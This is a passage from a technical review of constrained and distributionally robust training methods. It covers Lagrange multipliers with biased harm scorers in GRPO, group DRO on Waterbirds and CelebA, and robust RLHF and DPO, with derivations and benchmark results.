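| PPO with multipliers, real | 98.6 | 89.1 | 0.737 |
| Combined first, synthetic | 81.0 | 78.4 | 0.436 |
| Standardized first, synthetic | 85.3 | 83.0 | 0.516 |
| PPO with multipliers, synthetic | 89.5 | 81.2 | 0.536 |

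Standardizing first does better than combining first in every column, but PPO avoids more collisions than either. None of the three reaches 99% in the two columns shown. Even on real scenes, the new method's plans led to an at-fault collision 4.3% of the time, more than four times the limit.

The mathematics experiment rewarded short solutions to school problems and treated correctness as a constraint. For the model with 7 billion weights, the target was 95% correct. On the test set, standardizing first gave 88.7%, while combining first gave 73.1% with solutions less than half as long, in effect trading correctness for brevity. The model with 3 billion weights got 80.2% against a target of 90%. Girgis and colleagues report that the models met all these targets in training and call the difference on test problems small, but that understates a gap of nearly ten percentage points.

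### What a biased scorer does to a limit

Han allowed the model to help with at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at most 10% of legitimate ones. Each of these limits, which he calls budgets, had its own multiplier. To measure the two rates, he gave each request and answer to Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model he had not trained for the task, with questions such as whether the answer was a refusal. He then used the probability Qwen3.5-4B assigned to "yes" or "no".

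Under GRPO, the scorer only has to rank the answers within each group, and Qwen3.5-4B did this well. But the multiplier responds to the scorer's average, which must equal the true rate. On legitimate requests, the scorer's average refusal probability was 0.18, while a stronger model used as a judge counted only 2% of the answers as refusals, so the scorer overstated refusal by 0.16.

Let C be the true rate and b the scorer's bias, so that the opponent sees C + b and compares it with d. The multiplier moves between zero and a cap λ_max, and it can come to rest in three ways:

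- Interior: λ lies between zero and the cap. It stops moving only if C + b = d, so the true rate is d − b.
- Inactive: λ is zero. It stays there if C + b ≤ d, so the true rate is at most d − b.
- Saturated: λ is at the cap. It stays there if C + b ≥ d, so the true rate is at least d − b.

The effective limit in each case is d − b. For refusals this was 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06, which is impossible to meet because a refusal rate can't be negative. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising, reaching 1.5 to 3.0 in 80 training steps, even though the model refused only about 2% of legitimate requests according to the judge. This penalized refusals more and more heavily, which worked against the limit on harm.

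### Calibration

Han corrects the scores before they reach the opponent. He had the judge label answers from an ordinary training run, then fitted a curve that converts each raw score into the share of answers with that score that were actually harmful or actually refusals. The curve never reverses the order of two scores. About 200 labels per question reduced the bias to roughly 0.01. The labels have to come from throughout the run because the bias in the harm scores changed as the model learned.

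The corrected scores go into the penalty and the multiplier's update, while the base reward keeps the raw scores. The fitted curve is a step function, so it can give two different answers the same score and remove the difference GRPO needs to compare them. In a run with another scorer, Han also used corrected scores in the base reward, and harm was 7.0% instead of 5.7%.

The main test used 1,037 adversarial prompts from four benchmarks, none of them seen in training. The policy was Qwen3-VL-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights. The figures are the percentages of answers that were harmful, averaged over three runs.

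| How training computes the advantage | No limit | Raw scores | Calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine, then standardize (plain GRPO) | 8.9 | – | 10.2 |
| Standardize each signal first | 8.9 | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| Do not divide | 13.1 | 11.9 | 6.1 |

Both repairs matter. In the top row, the scores are right but standardizing cancels the multiplier, so the measured harm rate stayed between 15% and 21% even as λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7. In the middle column, the multiplier works but responds to the wrong numbers. With both repairs, harm fell from 8.9% to 4.8% and was lower than under plain GRPO in every run. Part of the difference between the last two rows may come from how far training moves the model, since the undivided version moved only about half as far from its starting point.

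The improvement was larger on HADES, a benchmark that hides harmful intent in specially optimized images and was not used in training or calibration. The untrained model gave harmful answers to 48.4% of HADES prompts. Plain GRPO reduced this to 28.9%, the raw limits to 23.6% and the calibrated limits to 12.8%.

Simpler fixes left more harm than calibration did. Without division, removing the refusal limit left harm at 9.1%, compared with 6.1% with calibration. Raising that limit to 0.26 to offset the bias of 0.16 gave 9.5% harm in a single run, probably because the scorer also underestimated harm early in training. In the same setting, calibrating only the refusal scores gave 8.1%, calibrating only the harm scores gave 8.7%, and calibrating both gave 7.1%.

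### What the value of λ reveals

Han also produced the end states on purpose by distorting the scores of Jev, a commercial model whose scores were closer to the true rates. He raised every probability either to the power 0.3, which turns 0.1 into 0.5, or to the power 3, which turns 0.1 into 0.001. Neither changes the order of the answers. He used the distorted scores only in the penalty and the multiplier, with d = 0.10 and no division. Harm is the average of three runs, and λ comes from one of them.

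| Scores used for the constraint | Final λ for harm | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated, p^0.3 | 10 (the cap) | 7.1 |
| Unchanged | 1.42 | 7.5 |
| Calibrated | 1.84 | 5.8 |
| Deflated, p³ | 0 | 12.2 |

The last model was the most harmful of the four and no better than a model trained without a limit. Judged by the multiplier alone, it would have looked the safest, because λ had dropped to zero and the limit appeared to be met. A multiplier of zero means only that the scorer's average is at or below d. A high multiplier may reflect real violations, a scorer that exaggerates them, or an update in which λ has no effect. Labelling a few hundred answers and comparing their true rate with the scorer's average distinguishes these cases, and also predicts the end state before the constrained run begins.

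The final λ is also not a reliable guide to the right fixed penalty. Training with λ fixed at 1.42 gave 12.0% harmful answers, compared with 7.6% in the run where λ varied and ended at 1.42. Fixing λ at 2, its peak in that run, gave 8.1%. With only 80 steps, the earlier values of λ affect the result as well as the final one.

Lowering the calibrated limit did reduce the harm rate. On the Jev scores, limits of 20%, 10% and 5% led to harm rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%. The run with the 5% limit ended before reaching it, and λ was still rising.

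The evidence comes from a small model. In a check with an 8-billion-parameter model that already met the limits, the method had nothing to improve, and the calibrated multipliers correctly stayed at zero. Uncalibrated multipliers raised harm from 3.7% to 4.7%.

The policy, the scorer in the main test and the judge all belong to the Qwen family. Han refitted the correction on labels from a Llama model and got nearly the same result, 6.6% against 6.1%, but a Qwen judge still graded the answers. One person labelled 200 answers and largely agreed with the judge, but the judge missed 28% of the answers that person considered harmful. A second judge, which could see the images, was stricter and put one calibrated model at 12.6%, compared with 7.1% from the first judge.

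The remaining harm is also considerable. The 12.8% harm rate on HADES exceeds the 10% limit set in training, and an attacker can try more than once. When Han sampled three answers per prompt, at least one was harmful for 10.3% of the prompts with calibration, down from 19.2% without it. Instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests worked about as well on harm, with rates of 5.0% on the main test and 12.4% on HADES. Compared with that instruction, training mainly reduced needless refusals. On 100 legitimate requests chosen because they look risky, the calibrated model refused 4%, while the instructed model refused 25%.

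### Conflicting evidence, hybrid cars and robot arms

*CARGO-VL* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pair of limits for a model that receives an image and text that may contradict each other. The model should answer if either source supports an answer and abstain if neither does. One multiplier penalizes unsupported answers and another penalizes needless abstention. On a test of conflicting evidence, the model abstained in 1.1% of cases with adjustable multipliers and in 42.0% with fixed penalties. The comparison included only one pair of fixed penalties.

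They subtract the costs from the reward before standardizing, the order Girgis and colleagues warn against. Each group has only two responses, so the standardized scores always have the same size and opposite signs, and λ can matter only by changing which response scores higher. It can do that here because the costs and the reward do not always favour the same response.

Another way to protect a penalty is to add it after the division. Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026) do this in *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* for a simulated hybrid car that must end a trip of 3,605 steps with its battery near a target charge. They subtract a term proportional to the final error in charge from the standardized advantage, and raise the term's weight while too few trips end on target. On average, 75.4% of trips met the target, compared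 with 27.4% for PPO with a multiplier. Fuel and other running costs stayed within 3.7% of the optimum.

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the method of Girgis and colleagues to robot arms that follow everyday-language instructions, such as putting a bowl on a plate, without touching an obstacle. The arms train inside a model that predicts video of what they would do, so training causes no real collisions. A small network estimates the probability of contact at each step, and an attempt's risk score is the average of that probability over its 16 riskiest steps.

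The chosen policy had a predicted cost of 0.101, about half the limit of 0.2. In the simulator, though, the arm hit something in about 27% of attempts, averaged over 16 tasks, down from 36% before this training. The predicted cost and the collision rate can differ this much partly because of how the cost is defined. An attempt with certain contact in two of 16 steps has a cost of 2/16 = 0.125, which is within the limit even though the arm has hit the obstacle. According to the paper, meeting the limit on predicted cost doesn't establish that the original constraint holds in use.

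The arm completed 53% of the simulated tasks without a collision, compared with 45% for the best earlier method. On real arms, it did so in 35 of 50 trials, compared with 18 for the best competing method. It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the adjustable multiplier, λ. The researchers replaced λ with a fixed weight on one simulated task, and safe completions fell only from 48% to 46%. Raising the starting value of λ from 0.2 to 0.6 lowered safe completions from 58% to 26%, because a run of 20 to 100 updates left little time to correct a poor starting value.

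## Training classifiers for the group they serve worst

A limit on an average lets good results offset bad ones, as when very safe answers make up for harmful ones in Safe RLHF. Similarly, a classifier can label nearly all images correctly and still fail on many images of one rare kind. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) addresses this with an opponent that picks the worst data from an ambiguity set instead of setting a penalty weight.

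Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. About 95% of the training birds appear on the matching background, so the network can classify most of them correctly from the background alone. The 4,795 training images include 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

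A network trained to minimize average loss averaged 97.3% accuracy on test images when each group was weighted by its share of the training set, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. The gap was wider on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits where the task is to recognize blond hair and few of the blond people are men. Average accuracy there was 94.8%, and accuracy on the worst group was 41.1%.

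### An opponent that reweights the groups

Let L_g(θ) be the average loss on group g of a network with weights θ. Group DRO plays the game

min over θ of max over q of Σ q_g L_g(θ)

where the group weights q_g are at least zero and add up to one. Against a fixed network, the opponent's best move is to put all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so the network is really minimizing its worst group's loss.

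An earlier algorithm did pick the worst group outright at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their opponent moves gradually. It multiplies each group's weight by the exponential of that group's loss, then rescales the weights to add up to one:

q_g ← q_g · exp(ηL_g) / Σ_h q_h · exp(ηL_h)

Suppose an easy group has a loss of 0.2 and a hard group a loss of 1.0, with equal weights and a step size η of 1. The exponentials are 1.22 and 2.72, so the new weights are 0.31 and 0.69. The network then takes a gradient step on the reweighted loss, in which the hard group counts more than twice as much as the easy one. If the losses stayed the same for another round, the weights would become 0.17 and 0.83. The weights stop changing once all groups with nonzero weight have equal losses.

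Each update uses a small batch of examples, and training takes less than 5% longer than usual. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps, so halving the error takes four times as many steps. The proof covers the average of all the networks from training, so it has the same weakness as the average-iterate guarantees for robots.

A simpler alternative is to fix the group weights in advance, usually in inverse proportion to group size. For convex losses, some set of fixed weights gives the same model as DRO. This equivalence fails for networks, much as no fixed penalty solves the cosine problem. In an example with two data points, DRO achieves a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of fixed weights gives 1.0. In experiments with tuned settings, fixed weights came close to DRO on Waterbirds, with worst-group accuracy of 88.0%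 against 91.4%. On MultiNLI, where a network judges whether one sentence follows from another, fixed weights reached only 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO.

### Ambiguity sets

Group DRO lets the opponent choose any mix of the known groups. When nobody has defined groups, the ambiguity set usually contains every distribution Q within some distance ρ, the radius, of the training distribution P. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that P and Q give to example i, three common measures of distance are:

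- KL divergence: Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ).
- Chi-square divergence: Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ.
- Wasserstein distance: the lowest cost of turning P into Q by moving probability from one example to another, where cost is the amount moved times the distance it travels.

If the set is defined by KL or chi-square divergence, the opponent can only reweight examples already in the data, whereas Wasserstein distance also lets it alter them, for instance by changing an image slightly. The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) points out that if the set contains every possible distribution, the opponent picks the single worst case.

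The opponent's best weights under KL follow from a short calculation. If ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, the opponent maximizes Σ qᵢℓᵢ while keeping the divergence at or below ρ and the weights adding up to one. With a multiplier α for the radius and μ for the sum, its Lagrangian is

Σ qᵢℓᵢ − α(Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ) − ρ) − μ(Σ qᵢ − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each qᵢ is zero:

ℓᵢ − α(log(qᵢ/pᵢ) + 1) − μ = 0

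Solving for qᵢ gives pᵢ exp(ℓᵢ/α) times a factor that is the same for every example. Since the weights add up to one,

qᵢ = pᵢ exp(ℓᵢ/α) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/α)

If all examples start out equally likely, the worst weights are proportional to exp(loss/α). *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2019) calls this opponent a Boltzmann adversary, after the physics formula for how particles spread over energy levels. α is a Lagrange multiplier that sets how heavily the opponent is penalized for departing from the training data. A search over one variable finds α for a given radius, and *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) uses such a search when training a language model.

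The table applies the formula to two equally common examples with losses of 0.2 and 1.0.

| α | Weight on easy example | Weight on hard example | Radius ρ | Worst-case average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.0008 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.074 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

The middle row matches the group DRO round above because updating equal weights with η = 1 is the same calculation as the KL formula with α = 1.

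### What the radius means

*RAD-TFM* (2026) proves that the opponent can put all its weight on a subset of the data only if the radius is at least −log of that subset's share. Waterbirds on land make up 56 of the 4,795 training images, so they require a radius of at least 4.45. But that radius also lets the opponent put all its weight on any other 56 images, including the blurriest or the mislabelled ones. *Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications* (2020) shows that increasing the radius beyond the logarithm of one over the smallest probability has no effect. For 4,795 equally likely images, this limit is 8.48, which is enough for the opponent to put all its weight on one image.

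The right radius depends on the data the model will be used on. If the mix of birds and backgrounds stays as it was in training, a radius of zero is enough. The radius must be at least 1.54 if half the images in use show waterbirds on land, and at least 4.45 if all of them do. The engineer can't work out which radius to choose from the training images, because they are identical in all three cases. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) therefore treats the radius as an assumption. If the new distribution lies within that radius of the training distribution, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the real loss.

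Some formulas compute a radius from data. *A General Framework for Learning-Based Distributionally Robust MPC of Markov Jump Systems* (2021), for example, uses one from information theory. These formulas account for sampling error, the chance difference between a sample and the population it came from, but not for a move to a different population.

### Networks that fit all their data

Sagawa and colleagues mainly found that group DRO often fails in large networks under standard training. These networks label practically every training image correctly, including those from rare groups, so the opponent has almost no training errors to target.

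Two forms of regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly, changed the outcome. One penalized large network weights 1,000 to 10,000 times more strongly than usual. The other, early stopping, ended training after a single pass through the images instead of 50 or 300. The table gives percent accuracy in the worst group.

| Dataset and training | Ordinary, training data | Ordinary, test data | Group DRO, training data | Group DRO, test data |
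|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
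| MultiNLI, early stopping | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

On CelebA, group DRO with standard training had no higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary training. With early stopping it reached 88.3%, more than twice as high. Adding regularization to ordinary training lowered worst-group accuracy on both image tasks, because a network that can't fit everything loses accuracy on the rare groups first. On Waterbirds, group DRO gained 17 percentage points even without regularization, so the paper's summary that it does no better than ordinary training without regularization is too strong for that task.

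Even with a strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points in the smallest Waterbirds group, compared with 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tunable constant. The added term makes the opponent put extra weight on small groups. It raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

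### Why the weights stop mattering

When every loss is zero, any weighted average of them is also zero, so the opponent's choice of weights no longer affects the objective. That alone doesn't explain the result, because many networks fit the training data perfectly and reweighting might lead to a better one. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that under certain conditions reweighting leads to the same network as training without it.

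Take a linear model with three weights and two training examples, x₁ = (1, 0, 1) with target 1 and x₂ = (0, 1, 1) with target −1. Each gradient step adds a multiple of x₁ and a multiple of x₂ to the model's weights. Starting from zero, the model always has the form ax₁ + bx₂, and fitting both targets requires

2a + b = 1 and a + 2b = −1

The only solution is a = 1 and b = −1, so the final model is (1, −1, 0). Counting the second example ten times as much changes how training reaches this model but not the model itself.

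The proof covers fixed weights and most kinds of DRO, as long as the weight on each example converges to a positive value. Zhai and colleagues checked it on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same linear model. They also extended the result to very wide neural networks trained with squared error, and showed that regularization makes much difference only if it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data.

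Classifiers usually minimize a loss that approaches zero but never reaches it, so the model's weights keep growing. In linear models, the boundary between the classes then approaches the one with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training points. Giving some training points more weight in the loss doesn't change which boundary that is. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that giving a point a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies don't change the point's distance from the boundary. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) give a formal account of the effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

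### Replies to the negative result

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the loss function. With the usual losses, a point on the correct side of the boundary with margin z has a loss of about exp(−z). Since w · exp(−z) = exp(−(z − log w)), a weight of 85 has the same effect as reducing the margin by 4.4, and this reduction becomes negligible as margins grow. If the loss falls like 1/z instead, a weight of 85 has the same effect as dividing the margin by 85, however large the margin is.

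In one setting with unbalanced classes, they proved that the widest-margin boundary has an error of at least 1/8. With the slower-falling loss, the error approaches zero as the sample grows, provided the rare class's weight is near the cube of the ratio between the class sizes. If the other class is ten times as common, that weight is about 1,000. In their experiments with neural networks, the slower-falling loss improved test accuracy by as much as 9% over the reweighted standard loss.

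Early stopping also works because reweighting helps rare classes early in training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without reweighting, the network separated the common digits from each other by step 40 but the rare ones only around step 183. With reweighting, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training ends in the same place with or without reweighting, so the benefit exists only if training stops before then.

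Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the negative theorems assume linear or extremely wide models and very long training. They add that two large benchmark studies found little improvement from such methods in real applications even with early stopping, so stopping early is not a general solution.

### Unknown groups, wrong labels and too much caution

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but imperfect labels can be good enough. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with "wearing lipstick" in place of sex and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Accuracy in the worst of the four real groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% with ordinary training.

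Automatic labels did less well in a comparison by Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. The tool they used, which sorts images by which parts influenced the network's decision, produced no usable groups for four of nine datasets. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, group DRO raised the average accuracy across groups from 72.5% to 79.2% with correct labels, but only to 73.5% with automatic ones.

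Reweighting can't help a group that is missing from the data. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, removed every waterbird on land and every landbird on water from the training set. Group DRO then reached 27.6% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 33.4% for ordinary training. Their method, which creates the missing combinations by pasting birds onto other backgrounds, reached about 92%.

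The images within a group may also differ between training and testing. If the 56 waterbirds on land in the training set all stand in forests, group DRO offers no protection against errors on waterbirds at a beach. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) introduces test sets with this kind of shift and also lets the opponent change the distribution of images within each group to a limited extent.

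Outliers are more dangerous when the opponent weights individual examples. Suppose 99 examples each have a loss of 0.2 and one mislabeled example has a loss of 5. Under the KL formula with α = 1, the mislabeled example receives 55% of the weight, so the model learns mainly from an error. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that Waterbirds contains mislabeled examples. Group DRO is less vulnerable because it weights group averages. With the same losses, one wrong label raises the average loss of the largest Waterbirds group by about 0.001, but raises that of the smallest from 0.20 to 0.29.

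Protecting against the worst case also lowers accuracy elsewhere. In the tuned comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5% on Waterbirds and from 94.9% to 92.9% on CelebA. When they set the constant C for small groups to 4 instead of 2, the classifier did better on waterbirds on land but worse on landbirds on land.

With a large KL or Wasserstein radius, the model prepares for populations that will never occur. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) tries to limit this in planning problems by using a single budget for both distances. Raising the probability of a rare disaster then uses up the budget through both the KL and Wasserstein terms.

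### Group DRO against simpler methods

The main alternative is last-layer retraining. An engineer trains the network as usual, then retrains only its final layer on a small held-out set with the same number of examples from each group. The idea is that the network has already learned to recognize birds, but its last layer relies too much on the background. This version, called deep feature reweighting, needs group labels only for the held-out set.

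Hill and colleagues found that retraining works mainly because the held-out data are better balanced than the training set. When the held-out data were just as unbalanced, retraining brought no improvement. The balance need not be exact, however. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) maintained the worst-group accuracy of deep feature reweighting on Waterbirds and CelebA with an unequal mix, which helps when rare examples are expensive to collect.

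The table compares worst-group test accuracy (%) in recent benchmarks, including one in *SAGE* (2026). Camelyon17 is a set of tissue images in which the hospital's staining colours are a misleading clue to cancer.

| Benchmark | Ordinary | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, *SAGE* | 73.2 | 89.9 | 92.9 |
| CelebA, *SAGE* | 44.6 | 88.9 | 88.3 |
| Waterbirds, Roder and Schweighofer | 74.9 | 82.2 | 90.7 |
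| Waterbirds without rare groups, Roder and Schweighofer | 33.4 | 27.6 | 15.1 |
| Camelyon17 with tiny rare groups, Delzer and Bender | 9.2 | 53.9 | 23.0 |

When rare groups have at least dozens of examples, last-layer retraining matches or beats group DRO with fewer labels and less computation. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also reweighted individual training examples, which improved on last-layer retraining by another percentage point on average over four datasets. Group DRO's score in the third row may be lower partly because Roder and Schweighofer used average accuracy to decide when to stop training, to avoid using group labels at that stage, whereas Sagawa and colleagues used worst-group accuracy in their tuned comparison.

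The ranking of the two methods changes when data are very scarce. Delzer and Bender limited eight of their nine datasets to 800 training images each, with eight in each rare group. Group DRO did better than last-layer retraining on the worst group in seven of the nine datasets. The comparison put last-layer retraining at a disadvantage, because it had to reuse 32 images the network had already fitted instead of using new ones.

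Methods that use explanations of the network's decisions did better than both on seven datasets. The most consistent one alters images until the network's answer changes, and a teacher then judges whether it should have changed. In the experiments, the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, so this method used information that the others lacked. The results are also noisy because each rare group had only two validation images for choosing among the trained models.

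## Preference training against worst-case data

The opponent in DRO can also choose the preference data used to train a chat model. A preference dataset contains prompts, pairs of answers and annotators' choices, and each of these can shift. Users may ask about subjects the annotators never saw, or want different things from an answer than the annotators did. The answers shift during training, as the model's answers become less like the ones annotators compared.

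In most of the methods below, the opponent can only change how much each recorded comparison counts. It can give more weight to a rare kind of prompt or to annotators who disagreed with the majority, but it can't add prompts or preferences that aren't in the data.

### Robust reward models and robust RLHF

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use such an opponent twice, first against the reward model and then against the language model. If y⁺ is the answer an annotator chose and y⁻ the one the annotator rejected, the reward model solves

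min over r of max over Q of E_Q[−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))]

where Q can be any distribution within a radius ρ of the training data. The distance is total variation, ½Σ|qᵢ − pᵢ|, the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other.

At each step, the algorithm draws a small batch of comparisons, computes the loss on each, solves for the worst weights and takes a gradient step on the reweighted loss. Under total variation, the opponent moves a share ρ of the total weight from the comparisons with the lowest losses to the one with the highest. In a batch of 16, the size Mandal and colleagues used on each processor, every comparison starts with about 6% of the weight. With ρ = 0.2, the three lowest-loss comparisons drop to zero and the highest-loss one rises to 26%. It rises to 46% with ρ = 0.4 and 100% with ρ = 1. As with mislabelled images, one wrong choice by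 an annotator can then dominate the step.

When the reward is linear in fixed features, the average of the weights from all steps provably approaches the solution. That proof doesn't cover neural networks, so when the reward model is a neural network, Mandal and colleagues keep the best version found during training.

In the second stage, the language model answers each prompt in a batch, and the opponent then shifts weight to the prompts where the reward minus the drift penalty is lowest. The last iterate provably converges for policies with log-linear probabilities trained with natural policy gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the model's behaviour. The proof assumes that the opponent gives every prompt some weight, but under total variation its best reply usually gives at least one prompt zero weight once ρ reaches 1/n in a batch of n. The experiments use PPO instead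 and multiply its rewards and advantages by the opponent's weights.

### Results on unfamiliar prompts

Mandal and colleagues trained reward models on 400,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback, a collection of preference data. They tested the models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%. The table shows percentages for a model built on Google's Gemma-2B, averaged over five runs.

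| Radius ρ | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Standard error of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.5 | 45.0 | 81.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 96.6 | 44.3 | 80.8 | 68.9 | 72.7 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 97.1 | 42.5 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 72.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 87.2 | 33.5 | 71.2 | 52.1 | 61.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.0 | 60.6 | 32.3 | 48.2 | 44.7 | 46.4 | 8.7 |

The best radius improved the average by 0.6 points, mostly through reasoning. Accuracy on hard chat fell, and safety stayed the same. Larger radii made the reward model much worse and its results vary widely between runs, the clearest sign of instability in this line of work. The largest gain reported for a reward model, 23.4 points on a set of mathematics problems, comes from a single run with ρ = 0.4. At that radius, reasoning accuracy over five runs was almost 15 points below ordinary training. For a reward model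 built on Mistral-7B, no radius improved the average. Ordinary training scored 79.3%, and the best robust version 78.8%.

Robust PPO improved Gemma slightly. With ρ = 0.1, accuracy rose from 66.9% to 68.1% on HHH Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and from 59.9% to 61.6% on the chat benchmark MT-Bench. On RewardBench, accuracy at the same radius rose from 14% to 38% on the mathematics problems but fell for all six programming languages. The Mistral results are hard to interpret because ordinary PPO scored 42.1% on HHH Alignment, worse than guessing, and the robust versions ranged from 34.3% to 57.4% with no clear pattern across radii.

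These test prompts differ from the training prompts, so no reweighting of the training data can produce them. Measured prompt by prompt, the distance between the two distributions is 1, the maximum, so a guarantee for ρ = 0.2 doesn't cover the test distribution. The distance between the training and test topic mixes may be much smaller, but the researchers did not estimate it.

Mandal and colleagues also applied the opponent to DPO, which trains the language model directly on comparisons, and the gains were steadier. With ρ = 0.4, Mistral improved from 75.5% to 80.6% on HHH Alignment and from 67.7% to 72.1% on MT-Bench. It also improved by two points on held-out data from Unified-Feedback, which had no distribution shift. Protecting against other distributions normally lowers accuracy on the original one, so part of the benefit probably comes from training more on hard comparisons.

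### Robust DPO with two other distances

In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) let the opponent shift prompts, answers and preferences together. They write that alternating gradient steps between the two players are unstable and impractical for large language models, so they replace the opponent with a formula.

In the KL version, each comparison has a weight proportional to exp(loss/τ), the same rule as for images, with τ in place of α. The engineer sets τ instead of the radius. In the Wasserstein version, the opponent can alter the examples slightly, and for a small radius this has nearly the same effect as adding a penalty to the DPO loss:

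DPO loss + ρ · √(average of ‖∇_z ℓ(z)‖²)

Here ℓ(z) is the loss on comparison z, and the gradient measures how fast the loss changes when the input changes. Words can't change by a small amount, so in practice the gradient is taken with respect to the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model.

The clearest test of a shift in preferences used GPT-2, an early language model, and a classifier that scored GPT-2's texts for fear and anger from 0 to 1. A simulated annotator gave fear 90% of the weight during training, and the evaluation gradually shifted weight towards anger. DPO did best near the training mix and got much worse as the mix changed, while both robust versions stayed steady.

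This shift was mild, however. Suppose one text scores 1 for fear and 0 for anger, and another scores the reverse. The training annotator prefers the fearful text 69% of the time, so 31% of the labels for such pairs favour the angry text. An annotator who cares only about anger would choose the fearful text 27% of the time. Even for this most extreme pair, a KL radius of 0.37 covers the change. If all the training labels had favoured the fearful text, no KL radius would have been enough.

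Xu and colleagues also trained Llama models on prompts from the HelpSteer2 dataset. ArmoRM, a reward model that rates 19 qualities such as honesty and coherence, supplied the preferences. In one experiment, they trained on two qualities at a time and tested on five. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five, including qualities used in training, so a shift between training and test can't explain the whole advantage. In another experiment, they trained on ArmoRM's overall score and tested on standard benchmarks (figures in percent).

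| Model and method | Following instructions | Mathematics | Multistep reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, DPO | 55 | 8 | 36 | 30 |
| 3B, Wasserstein | 62 | 6 | 36 | 30 |
| 3B, KL, τ = 0.005 | 74 | 19 | 35 | 32 |
| 8B, DPO | 62 | 3 | 44 | 33 |
| 8B, KL, τ = 0.01 | 75 | 22 | 36 | 37 |

The KL version did much better than DPO on instruction following and mathematics, but on the larger model it scored eight points lower in multistep reasoning. The comparison leaves out the models' scores before preference training, so the gain in mathematics may only mean that the KL version damaged this ability less than DPO did.

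The values of τ are also extreme. At τ = 0.005, if one comparison's loss is 0.1 higher than another's, the formula gives it about 485 million times as much weight. One comparison therefore dominates each batch unless the losses are nearly equal. An opponent this strong ruined the reward models of Mandal and colleagues, but DPO seems to tolerate it.

Robustness can also require more data. Xu and colleagues prove that, for log-linear policies, the error in a robustly trained policy's weights shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, while ordinary DPO's error shrinks with the square root. By these bounds, halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of four times as much.

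### Regression to relative reward

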